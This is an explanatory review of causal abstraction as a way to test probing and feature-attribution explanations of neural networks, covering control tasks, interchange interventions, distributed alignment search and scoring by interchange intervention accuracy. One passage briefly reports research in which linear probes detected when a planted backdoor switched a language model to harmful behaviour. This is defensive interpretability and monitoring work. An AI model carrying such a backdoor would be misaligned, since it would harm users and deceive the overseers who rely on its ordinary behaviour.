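# Using causal abstractions to evaluate probing and feature attribution methods for neural networks

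## What probes and feature attributions claim, and why the claims need a test

Probing and feature attribution are methods for explaining what happens inside a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on numbers set by training rather than on rules a person wrote. Probing measures what information can be read from the network's internal activity. Feature attribution scores how much a piece of the input, or a part of the network, contributed to an output. Researchers can check claims from both methods by experiment. They write the proposed explanation as a small causal model, match its variables to parts of the network, change those parts, and see whether the network and the model respond alike. This check is based on causal abstraction, the theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a complicated one.

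*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) set out the method and argued that it fills gaps left by probes and attributions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still counts probes among the most widely used tools for analysing a network's representations and describes input attribution as common in explanation and debugging. It also advises researchers to treat a probe's result as a hypothesis to be tested with a causal experiment.

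### Representations and probes

A network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit computes one number, its activation, from activations in earlier layers. A language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of activations for each token at every layer. A representation is a network's activations at one location for a given input. The location can be a whole layer, a single token position within it, or only some of the units there. For example, a language model might compute several hundred numbers at its fourth layer for the word "dog" in "the dog barks", and together those numbers are one representation.

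A reader can't interpret these numbers by looking at them, so researchers use probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a concept from a representation. Potts (2021) describes the procedure in the lecture slides *Causal abstractions of neural networks*. The researcher runs many inputs through the trained network, keeping its parameters fixed, and records the representation at one location for each input. The researcher then labels each representation for the concept of interest, such as the word's part of speech, and trains the probe to predict the labels from the representations. The probe's accuracy is the share of correct predictions it makes on examples held out from training.

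The simplest choice is a linear probe, which computes one weighted sum of the activations for each possible label and outputs the label with the largest sum. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe is a small neural network and can pick up patterns that no weighted sum captures. High accuracy with either kind means that this classifier, with this training data, can decode the concept from these activations. Researchers usually draw the broader conclusion that the representation "encodes" the concept.

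### Control tasks and selectivity

One problem with the wider reading is that a probe is itself a trained model, so some of the information it appears to find may, as Potts notes, be in the probe. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that can label "walk" a verb by memorizing that word's tag, without any information about the word's role in the sentence.

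Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can do by such storage alone. They worked with ELMo, a 2018 language model, and the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text tagged with 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned one of the 45 tags at random to each distinct word and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. Grammar doesn't help with these arbitrary labels, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and reproducing the tag it had in training. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

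| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes have almost the same accuracy, but they differ on the control task. The large MLP does nearly as well on nonsense labels as on real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that the probe uses it there.

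Researchers still run such controls on current kinds of language model, and adapt them to the shortcuts a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict success or failure from the internal states of LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. A probe could use a state's position as a shortcut, because success is more common at some positions than others, so one control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1.

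Selectivity is a useful but rough correction for what the probe contributes. It assumes that control accuracy depends only on the probe, but *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy dropped substantially when the language model's parameters were random, so the representation evidently matters too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) raises a different objection. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best possible "probe" for that task is a lookup table with no trained parameters. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore penalises memorisation, even though knowing a language involves memorising a lot of vocabulary. This objection is stronger when the aim is to estimate how much information is present than when it is to find out whether the representation or the probe accounts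 for the accuracy.

Selectivity, however, does not show whether a network uses the information a probe finds. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every main verb in the training data was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same kind of network trained on an equal amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. The relevant words in the probe's test set did not appear in its training set, so memorised words cannot explain the result. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, the probe's accuracy fell to between 61% and 64%, still above chance and still about the same whether or not tense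 could have been useful in training.

### Feature attribution

Feature attribution methods divide the credit for a network's output on a single input among the parts of that input, such as words or pixels. Researchers can also apply them to units inside the network. The methods differ in what they count as a contribution.

Gradient methods measure how sharply the output would respond to a tiny change in each feature. For an image classifier, the result is often a saliency map, a picture that highlights the most influential pixels. Integrated gradients refines this approach by adding up the sensitivities along a path from a blank input to the real one. LIME uses only the network's inputs and outputs. It generates many copies of the input with some features missing, records the network's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights are the features' scores. SHAP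 also compares outputs with features present and absent, but it averages the effect of adding a feature over many combinations of the other features.

Feature attributions may not measure what the reader wants to know. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a gradient describes an infinitesimal change, while people usually want to know what would happen if a word were removed. Methods that do remove the word must replace it with something, often a blank or a random token. If the network wasn't trained on such inputs, its output may reflect how it handles unfamiliar text more than the effect of the missing word. (Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs and are presenting a rival product, a model built to be interpretable, but the technical point does not depend on that.) Barez and colleagues add that different attribution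 methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction.

### Interventions

A researcher can find out what a part of the network does by intervening on it, which means setting a variable or activation to a chosen value and letting the rest of the computation run. In the formal definition that Geiger and colleagues use, a causal model has an equation for each variable, giving its value in terms of the other variables. Intervening on a variable replaces its equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged.

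A successful probe shows that a property can be predicted from a network's activations, but not that changing those activations would change the network's output. Similarly, a barometer reading predicts rain, but moving the needle wouldn't cause it.

In medicine or economics, interventions are expensive, sometimes unethical, and confounded by unrecorded causes. Neural networks have none of these problems. An experimenter can read every unit, set any of them to any value, and rerun the same input with everything else unchanged. Geiger and colleagues therefore call networks "completely closed and controlled systems." The difficulty is finding a description that a person can use. Anyone can already explain a network's output by walking through the arithmetic, according to a Stanford AI Lab blog post. That explanation is complete and correct, but it does not help anyone decide whether the network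 treats all groups fairly or is safe to deploy.

Some attribution methods already intervene, at least on the input. Deleting a feature amounts to setting it to zero, and the Stanford AI Lab post treats LIME as a very simple causal analysis with two variables, the input and the output. An experimenter can see what happens between them only by also intervening on internal activations.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

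An explanation of a network can convince people without describing the network accurately. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will trust a wrong account of the prediction, which may be worse than having no account.

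Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human approval cannot measure faithfulness. People who could tell by inspection whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Showing that people work better with explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system because they could use the highlights to tell when the model was right, yet the highlights have no connection to how the model decides. They also advise against using human-supplied correct answers to score explanations, because a good method must also explain the model's mistakes.

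They also call for a graded notion of faithfulness. Any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, so it will fail to match the model on some inputs, and a critic who looks for one counterexample will generally find it. It is more practical to ask to what extent an explanation holds, and for which inputs.

### Two complaints, and the order of work

Geiger and colleagues object that a probe's success shows only correlation. They describe a small adding network in which one unit holds the exact sum of two inputs, so a probe reads the sum without error, but the unit has no influence on the output. They also object that feature attributions reduce a unit's role to one number, although many do measure causal effects. Two units that add different pairs of inputs can receive identical scores, and the scores don't show which inputs each unit combines. Geiger and colleagues attribute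 this to the limits of what a single number can express, not to a defect in integrated gradients.

The complaint about probes is the more serious of the two because it concerns the kind of evidence, not just the amount. It applies only to claims that the network uses the information, and a safety monitor may not need such a claim to raise an alarm. For example, Barez and colleagues describe simple linear probes that detected when a planted "backdoor" had switched a language model to harmful behaviour, scoring above 99% on a standard measure of detection (AUROC). Probes and attributions are also useful inside the causal method itself. A large network has an enormous number of places where a variable might be, and the Stanford AI Lab post recommends both tools for narrowing the search.

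To test an explanation, the researcher first states it as a high-level model, a short causal model with a variable for each quantity that the network supposedly computes. The researcher then specifies which part of the network corresponds to each variable, which is called the alignment. Next, the researcher runs the network on one input, swaps in the activations that the aligned part produced for another input, and makes the matching change in the high-level model. Repeating this over many pairs of inputs gives a score, the share of swaps after which the network and the high-level model produce the same output. Finally, the researcher questions any good score, because a bad explanation can also get one. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which a sufficiently complex mapping could match even a randomly initialised network to a causal model of the researcher's choice.

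## Write the proposed explanation as a causal model and match it to the network

The claim "the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third" is too vague to test. A causal model makes it precise by listing the quantities involved, the values each can take and how each depends on the others.

### Causal models

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, the equation that gives its value. In the usual causal diagram, an arrow runs from Y to X if changing Y alone can change the result of X's mechanism. Variables with no incoming arrows are inputs, those with no outgoing arrows are outputs, and the rest are intermediate. If the arrows form no loops, the inputs determine the values of all other variables.

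The running example, C+, adds three digits. It is a slightly simplified version of a model that Geiger and colleagues used in 2021 to explain the method.

| Variable | Range | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 0 to 9 | set by the input |
| S | 0 to 18 | S = x + y |
| T (output) | 0 to 27 | T = S + z |

On the input (1, 2, 3), C+ computes S = x + y = 3 and then T = S + z = 6. A second model that adds y and z first also gives 6. The two models agree on all 1,000 inputs, so comparing outputs on ordinary inputs can't show which one describes a network. But they have different intermediate variables, so they differ in which interventions are possible. Setting S to 9 in C+ changes the output to 9 + 3 = 12, but the second model has no variable for x + y and so no matching intervention.

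A neural network fits the same definition. Its variables are its units, their ranges are the real numbers, and its weights supply the mechanisms. Consider a network with three hidden units:

- h1 = x + y
- h2 = x + y + z
- h3 = z
- output = 1·h1 + 0·h2 + 1·h3

This network also adds the three digits, and its weights are simple enough that a reader can see how. For larger networks, researchers often use coarser variables. Geiger and colleagues treated each whole representation in BERT, a 2018 language model, as one variable. The variables form a grid with a row for each of BERT's 12 layers and a column for each token, and each representation depends on all those in the previous row.

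### When a high-level model abstracts a network

An alignment assigns each variable of the high-level model its own group of network units. The groups don't overlap, and any units left over are unmapped. The alignment also includes a value map for each group, which translates the group's activations into a value of the variable. For C+ and the adding network, the natural alignment matches S with h1, T with the output unit, and x, y and z with the input units, leaving h2 and h3 unmapped. The value maps are trivial here, since an activation of 3 in h1 means S = 3.

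C+ is a constructive abstraction of the network if intervening and then translating always gives the same result as translating and then intervening. Take the input (1, 2, 3) and set h1 to 9. The network outputs 9 + 3 = 12, which translates to S = 9 and T = 12. Going the other way, "set h1 to 9" translates to "set S to 9", and C+ then also gives T = 12. In symbols, with L for the network and H for the high-level model, the requirement is

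τ(L after intervention i) = H after intervention ω(i),

where τ translates complete states of the network, ω translates interventions, and the equation must hold for every intervention that has a translation. The adding network meets this requirement. There are 1,000 inputs and 19 possible values of S, and in all 19,000 combinations both outputs equal the chosen value plus z.

A network can easily fail this requirement. The adding network in Geiger and colleagues' objection to probes has the same hidden units but output weights of (0, 1, 0), so setting h1 to 9 leaves its output at 6, while C+ gives 12.

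Only interventions that set whole groups have a translation, so the requirement doesn't cover an experiment that changes h3 alone or half of a larger group. The requirement also allows the high-level model to omit some of the network's connections. In a trained network, the representation aligned with S might well depend on z, and a probe might be able to read z from it. C+ can still be a correct abstraction if that information about z doesn't affect the output. This is why a densely connected network can have an abstraction with only a few arrows.

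In a trained network, the value maps are less obvious than in this example. Geiger and colleagues (2025) construct them by running the same inputs through both models. If an input produces certain activations in the group aligned with S, and C+ computes S = 3 for that input, then the value map assigns 3 to those activations. The map assigns no value to activations that no input produces, so experimenters usually intervene with activations taken from another real input. If two inputs produce identical activations in the group but different values of S, no value map exists and the alignment is wrong.

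Causal abstraction predates its use on neural networks. Geiger and colleagues credit Beckers and Halpern (2019) with the explicit definition of constructive abstraction and trace the underlying idea to Simon and Ando (1961). *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies causal abstraction to the philosophical question of when a system implements a computation, treating the system as doing so when the computation is a causal abstraction of it.

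### Dropping variables, merging variables and merging values

Every alignment is equivalent to three operations carried out in order. Marginalization drops the unmapped units and connects whatever fed into them directly to whatever they fed. Variable merge turns each group of units into a single variable. Value merge then treats different values of that variable as the same.

In the adding network, marginalization removes h2 and h3. With h3 gone, z affects the output directly, and the output's mechanism becomes h1 + z. Each remaining group has one unit and each activation has its own meaning, so there is nothing to merge.

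A second example from the same 2025 paper, a task called hierarchical equality, uses all three operations. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is True if both pairs are equal or both are unequal. For example, (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, triangle) and (pentagon, square, triangle, square) are True, while (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square) is False. The obvious high-level model has two intermediate variables. Y1 records whether the first pair is equal, Y2 records the same for the second pair, and the output is True when Y1 and Y2 agree.

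Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to implement this model. Two input units represent each shape, with the values (0.012, −0.301) for a pentagon, (−0.812, 0.456) for a square and (0.682, 0.333) for a triangle. If the first two shapes are (a1, a2) and (b1, b2), four hidden units compute a1 − b1, a2 − b2, b1 − a1 and b2 − a2, with zero in place of any negative result. These four activations add up to a distance p, which is zero only when the two shapes are the same. Four more units do the same for the second pair, giving a distance q. The next layers combine the distances into one number:

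|p − q| − (1 − ε)(p + q), where ε is a small positive constant.

When both pairs are equal, p and q are zero and so is the result. When exactly one pair is equal, the result is ε times the other pair's distance, which is positive. When both pairs are unequal, the result is negative, provided that ε is below about 0.89 for these shapes. A positive result therefore means False, and anything else means True. (The paper attaches the label "True" to this output, which reverses the answer on every input.)

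The alignment matches Y1 with the first four hidden units and Y2 with the other four. Marginalization drops the later hidden layer. Variable merge combines two input units into one shape and four hidden units into one variable, whose values are lists of four numbers. With three shapes, only seven lists are possible. The list is all zeros when the shapes match, and there is a distinct list for each of the six ordered pairs of different shapes. Value merge maps the all-zero list to True and the other six to False.

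We can merge those six lists only because the rest of the network gives the same answer for all of them. Their distances differ, but this affects only the size of the final number, not the answer. We can check this with an intervention. With ε set to 0.1, the input (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square) gives a final number of about 0.16, so the answer is False. Replacing the four activations for the second pair with those from (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle), where the second pair is equal, reduces the distance q from 1.617 to zero. The final number becomes zero, and the answer changes to True. In the high-level model, changing Y2 from False to True also gives True.

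### How detailed the high-level model should be

A network usually has many correct abstractions, and some of them explain nothing. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any circuit (a part of a network that carries out some task) counts as an interpretation of itself. The other extreme is a model with no internal steps, which Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) call the trivial model in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. For the adding task, this would be T = x + y + z, which fits any network that adds correctly, however it does so.

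Useful explanations are somewhere in between, and the right level of detail depends on the question. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with bubble sort, a procedure that passes through a list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. A detailed model has variables for every comparison. Dropping those variables leaves a model of the list after each pass. Merging the passes and keeping only the final list gives a model that maps an unsorted list to a sorted one. All three models are correct, but finding a faulty comparison requires the most detailed one, while checking whether the output is sorted doesn't.

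The values each variable can take also matter. In an example by the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a bird learns to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson target, saying it pecked because the target was crimson is misleading, since it would have pecked at a scarlet one too. Similarly, a variable for the exact distance between two shapes would be too detailed for hierarchical equality, where the two shapes affect the answer only by being equal or unequal.

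A more detailed causal model involves more claims about the network, any of which could be wrong. This is a reason to try several models instead of settling on the first one that fits. Geiger and colleagues suggested in 2021 that linguistics and cognitive science could supply candidates, since both fields already have step-by-step accounts of tasks that networks perform. A person still has to think of the right candidate, however. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a discovery algorithm can recover a high-level model without anyone proposing it first. One assumption is that many low-level variables do similar jobs, which may be truer of some networks than others.

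### Where to look in the network

Even with a good high-level model, the researcher still has to find which parts of the network correspond to that model's variables. In a language model, a variable could correspond to any subset of units at any layer and token position. Alignment search tries candidate locations and keeps the one where the network's behaviour under intervention best matches the high-level model. The usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions on which the network and the high-level model give the same output.

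Researchers can't try every subset, so they narrow the search using what they know about the task. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues did this for a BERT model that classified how one sentence relates to another. For a variable describing the relation between two noun phrases, they considered only the representations at the words of those phrases and at the marker tokens that BERT adds to its input. Even so, testing 14 variables at 11 layers took 154 sets of experiments, averaging 1.15 hours each.

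If a restricted search finds no location that works, the result is hard to interpret, because the high-level model may be wrong or the variable may be somewhere the researcher didn't look. A match is easier to interpret, although a wide enough search will turn up some good matches by luck.

Searching over groups of units also assumes that each variable has its own units, but there is no particular reason to expect training to produce this. Several concepts can be spread over the same units, in which case no grouping of units gives a correct alignment, even if the network does exactly what the high-level model describes.

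### Distributed alignment search

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to deal with this problem. DAS uses training to find directions in a representation instead of individual units.

Their simplest example is a network that computes "x1 and x2" for inputs that are 0 or 1. It has two hidden units, whose activations are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

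- h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2
- h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2
- output = h1 + h2 − 1.8, where a positive number means True

The network is right on all four inputs. The proposed high-level model has two variables, V1 and V2, one for each input, and outputs True if both are true. Suppose the researcher aligns V1 with h1. The base input (the one the network is processing) is [0, 1], and the source input (the one that supplies the replacement) is [1, 1]. In the high-level model, replacing V1 changes the output to True. In the network, replacing h1 gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means False. The test therefore fails, even though the network contains both inputs.

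Rotating the two activations back by 20 degrees solves the problem. In the rotated coordinates, the base is [0, 1] and the source is [1, 1], so the first coordinate is exactly x1. Replacing that coordinate with the source's value turns the base into [1, 1]. Rotating forward again gives activations of 0.60 and 1.28, and an output of 0.08, which means True. The two tests use the same network and differ only in the coordinates in which the researcher makes the swap.

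A person can work out this rotation from the weights. For a real network, DAS learns it as follows:

1. Choose a location in the network and the number of coordinates, k, to assign to the variable.
2. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and record both representations at that location.
3. Rotate both representations with the same matrix, R.
4. Replace the k chosen coordinates of the rotated base with those of the rotated source.
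5. Rotate the result back, put it into the network in place of the original representation, and let the network finish its computation.
6. Compare the network's output with the high-level model's output after the matching intervention. Adjust R slightly to reduce the mismatch, and repeat with other pairs of inputs.

The last step adjusts R by gradient descent, the procedure also used to train networks. Only R changes, while the network and the high-level model stay fixed. Cross-entropy measures the mismatch, and is large when the network gives a low probability to the output that the high-level model predicts.

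The swap also has a compact formula. Let b and s be the base and source representations, and let R now contain only the k directions being swapped, one per row. The new representation is

b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb).

Rs and Rb are the source's and base's coordinates along those directions. The formula adds the difference, Rs − Rb, to the base along those directions and doesn't change anything at right angles to them. This version takes less compute to train because it only has to learn those directions. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses it to study how a Llama language model does arithmetic on cyclic concepts.

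The rotation R is an example of an alignment map, an invertible change of coordinates applied before matching parts of a representation to variables. A rotation neither adds nor removes information, and it can't bend the space. It is still quite flexible, since a full rotation of a representation with 768 activations, the size used in BERT, has 294,528 adjustable numbers. Maps that can also bend the space are flexible enough to fit wrong explanations.

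Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on networks trained to do hierarchical equality. Unlike with the handmade network, we can't tell how these networks work by inspecting their weights. They compared the two-variable model with two models that each have one intermediate variable, either the left-hand pair's equality or the first object's identity. The table gives IIA at the first layer, where chance is about 0.5. The DAS column gives the best result for networks with 16 units per layer.

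| High-level model | DAS | Brute-force search over groups of units | Unit alignment closest to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Left equality only | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

A researcher who had only searched over units would probably have rejected the two-variable model, which DAS matches perfectly. The good score for left equality is consistent with this, because the left-equality model is the two-variable model without Y2. A network that implements the two-variable model should therefore also fit the left-equality model, whose score rose to 0.99 with 32 units per layer. The low score for object identity is more informative, because it suggests that the first layer has already replaced the objects with the relation between them. The scores are somewhat inflated, since they come from the pairs used to train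 the rotation and from the best of three runs.

A causal model can also score perfectly when a more detailed explanation exists. In a second experiment, BERT judged pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found directions at the ninth layer that behaved exactly like a variable for whether one word entails the other. Geiger and colleagues then trained a second rotation inside those directions to test whether they would split into separate parts for the two words. They did, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. The directions therefore mostly stored the two words, from which later layers could compute the relation. The same check on the hierarchical equality network gave an IIA of 0.51, so that network does seem to store the relation itself.

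DAS finds the directions automatically, but the researcher still has to choose the location and the number of coordinates, k. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes that the standard method needs a manual search over k. To find the location, researchers typically train a separate rotation at each candidate layer and token position, which takes a lot of computation in a large model. *PLOT* (2026) is designed to reduce this computation with optimal transport, a mathematical technique for matching two collections so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. It measures the effects of intervening on each high-level variable and at each candidate location, then matches all the variables to locations at once.

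### One model for all inputs, or several

Trained networks rarely match a high-level model perfectly. If 70% of swaps succeed, the model might be right about most inputs and wrong about a few, or it might be a poor description that often happens to give the right output. The average doesn't distinguish these cases. Geiger and colleagues dealt with this in 2021 by looking for the largest set of inputs on which every swap succeeded. Pîslar and colleagues consider that too rigid, because a single failed swap excludes an input from the set.

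They instead allow different explanations for different inputs. They trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to add three numbers x, y and z, each from 1 to 10, and used DAS to look for partial sums at each layer. Up to layer 4, the three numbers were separate. By layer 11, only the complete sum remained. In the layers between, the causal model with a variable for x + y fitted better than those for y + z or x + z, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and can't use z while it is processing y. But none of the partial sums fitted perfectly. Pîslar and colleagues conclude that a middle layer represents different quantities for different inputs.

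A combined causal model divides the inputs into groups and assigns each group a high-level model, whose variables are active only for inputs in that group. For instance, a network might add x and y first when x is at most 3, add y and z first when x is between 4 and 6, and add all three at once when x is greater than 6. Each variable keeps the alignment that DAS found for it in the uncombined model.

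To form the groups, Pîslar and colleagues first test swaps between every pair of inputs, in both directions, for each candidate model. They then repeatedly pick the model that can cover the most unassigned inputs while keeping its IIA above a chosen threshold. Inputs that no model covers go to the trivial model, which makes no claim about internal steps. The strength of the explanation is the share of inputs assigned to the other models. IIA means little without this strength, because a researcher can always get perfect IIA by assigning every input to the trivial model.

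Combining models helped most when the required agreement was high. On a logic task with 64 possible inputs, such as "not (not X and Y)", one combination of two models covered 75% of the inputs with perfect agreement, while no single model in that comparison covered more than half. Another combination covered 88%, while each of its parts covered less than half. When the required agreement was 80%, single models covered every input, so combining them gained nothing.

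These gains call for some caution because the procedure forms the groups using the same swaps that determine the score. It also produces lists of inputs instead of a rule like "x is at most 3", and a list doesn't explain why the network would treat those inputs differently or predict what it will do with a new one. A combination is more convincing if the researcher can find a property that the inputs in each group share and then check it on inputs that weren't used to form the groups.

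*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) uses a similar division to find where an explanation fails. It links two inputs when swaps between them succeed in both directions, then looks for clusters in which at least 98% of the possible links are present. This separates inputs that the high-level model explains well from those it explains poorly. If the poorly explained inputs have something in common, the high-level model may be missing a variable for it.

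## Swap activations between inputs and score the agreement

Once researchers have a high-level model and an alignment, they test the match with interchange interventions, or swaps. If the alignment is right, each swap should affect the network's output exactly as the high-level model predicts.

### The procedure

1. Choose a variable of the high-level model, a base input and a source input.
2. Run the network on the source input and record the activations in the part aligned with that variable.
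3. Run the network on the base input, but replace that part's activations with the recorded ones. Let the rest of the computation run as usual.
4. Run the high-level model on the source input and record the variable's value. Then run it on the base input with the variable set to that value.
5. Compare the two outputs. The swap succeeds if they are the same.
6. Repeat with other pairs of inputs, and for each variable.

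One example aligns S in C+ with h1 in the adding network. For the base input (1, 2, 3), both C+ and the network output 6. For the source input (4, 5, 6), S and h1 are both 9. Replacing the base values of S and h1 with 9 changes both outputs from 6 to 12, so the swap succeeds. The source's third digit has no effect because z keeps its base value of 3.

The same swap fails in the other adding network because its output ignores h1. A probe would still find the same sum in h1 in both networks.

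### Interchange intervention accuracy

One successful swap could be luck, so researchers try many and report the IIA, the share that succeed. With n possible inputs, there are n² ordered pairs of a base b and a source s, and for one variable V

IIA = (1/n²) × the number of pairs (b, s) for which L(b, part ← s) = H(b, V ← s).

Here L(b, part ← s) is the network's output on b after the swap, and H(b, V ← s) is the high-level model's output after the matching swap. If the network outputs probabilities, its most probable answer counts as its output.

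When the base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and the comparison reduces to ordinary accuracy, as Geiger and colleagues noted in 2025. A network with perfect IIA must therefore also match the high-level model on every ordinary input, but a network can do that and still fail many swaps.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an example with two hidden units. The network computes "x1 and x2" for inputs that are 0 (false) or 1 (true):

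- h1 = 0.45·x1 + 0.05·x2
- h2 = 0.05·x1 + 0.5·x2
- output = h1 + h2 − 1, where a positive number means True

When both inputs are true, the result is 0.5 + 0.55 − 1 = 0.05, which means True. The other three inputs give negative results, so the network is right on all four. The proposed high-level model copies x1 into a variable V1 and x2 into a variable V2, and outputs True when both are true. The alignment matches V1 with h1 and V2 with h2. Each variable has 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which makes 32 swaps. The network's output differs from the high-level model's in six of them, so the IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%.

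| Unit swapped | Base (x1, x2) | Source (x1, x2) | Model's output before the swap | Model's output after | Network's result after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | False | True | 0 (False) |
| h1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | False | True | −0.05 (False) |
| h1 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | True | True | 0 (False) |
| h2 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | False | True | 0 (False) |
| h2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | False | True | −0.05 (False) |
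| h2 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | True | True | 0 (False) |

The swaps fail because each unit also depends slightly on the other input. When x1 is true, h1 is 0.5 if x2 is also true and 0.45 if it isn't. The network's output is above zero only when both of these small contributions are present, and the high-level model leaves them out.

Geiger and colleagues then adjusted the weights with a single step of interchange intervention training, which trains a network to match the high-level model's outputs after swaps. The adjusted network's IIA is 100%, but it gives the same four answers as before, so no test on ordinary inputs could distinguish it from the original.

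When the high-level model has several variables, a perfect IIA for each one separately does not establish causal abstraction. Suppose a network computes its answer in three separate places and outputs the majority. Swapping the activations in one place never changes the output, so single swaps reveal very little about what any one place computes. The test therefore also has to swap several variables at once, each from its own source. The handmade hierarchical equality network has 81 possible inputs, which gives 6,561 pairs for single swaps and 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources. Geiger and colleagues checked them all by computer, and the network passed.

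### Impactful pairs

Many swaps are easy tests because they don't change the high-level model's output. In C+, swapping S between (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 5) changes nothing, since S is 3 for both. A network in which h1 had no influence would also pass that test. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues therefore called a pair impactful if the swap changes the high-level model's output, and they calculated success rates from those pairs.

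The effect on the score depends on the task. The table gives the IIA, with all inputs equally likely, of a network that is right on every ordinary input but whose output never changes when the part is swapped. This network passes exactly when the pair isn't impactful.

| High-level model | Variable swapped | Impactful pairs | IIA with no response to the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| C+ | S | 93.3% | 6.7% |
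| Hierarchical equality, three shapes | Y1 | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| "x1 and x2" | V1 | 25% | 75% |

An IIA of 75% would thus be strong evidence for C+ but no evidence for the "and" model. The two-unit network's 81.25% is only slightly better than this baseline. Of its 32 swaps, 8 are impactful. The network succeeds on the 4 where the output should change from True to False and fails on the 4 where it should change from False to True. It outputs False whenever the base and source differ, so a network that always outputs False would do equally well on the impactful pairs.

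The problem is worst for variables that don't affect the output. For example, we could add to C+ a variable W = x × y that doesn't affect T, and align it with h2 in the adding network. The network's output doesn't depend on h2, so every swap succeeds and W gets an IIA of 100%, although nothing in the network multiplies x by y. None of these pairs is impactful, so none would count as a success in a score based on impactful pairs.

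The other pairs are still worth testing, because they show whether the network's output changes when it shouldn't. In two of the six failures in the "and" network, the high-level model's output stays at True but the network's changes to False. It is better to report the two success rates separately than to drop either one.

### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

IIA is one of many ways to measure how closely a high-level model matches a network. Geiger and colleagues (2025) define a general measure with three ingredients:

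- a similarity measure, which compares the network's state after an intervention, translated into high-level terms, with the high-level model's state after the matching intervention;
- a probability distribution over interventions, which determines how much each one counts;
- a statistic, such as the average, which combines the results into one number.

For IIA, the interventions are swaps, the similarity is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 otherwise, and the statistic is the average similarity. A researcher can also accept the high-level model as an approximate abstraction if its score is above a chosen cutoff. Geiger and colleagues don't recommend one version for all purposes. Safety may require a perfectly faithful explanation for some inputs, while perfect faithfulness matters less for others.

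These choices can decide the verdict. The following scores all come from the same "and" network and the same 32 swaps.

| How the swaps are scored | Score |
|---|---|
| Average over all 32 swaps | 81.25% |
| The same, but a result of exactly zero counts as True | 93.75% |
| Average over the 24 swaps with different base and source | 75% |
| Average over the 8 impactful swaps | 50% |
| Worst case over all swaps | 0% |

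Counting zero as True doesn't change any of the network's answers on ordinary inputs, but it removes four of the six failures. The worst-case score is zero because at least one swap fails. This score suits a claim that an explanation always holds, but it is the same whether one swap fails or a thousand do.

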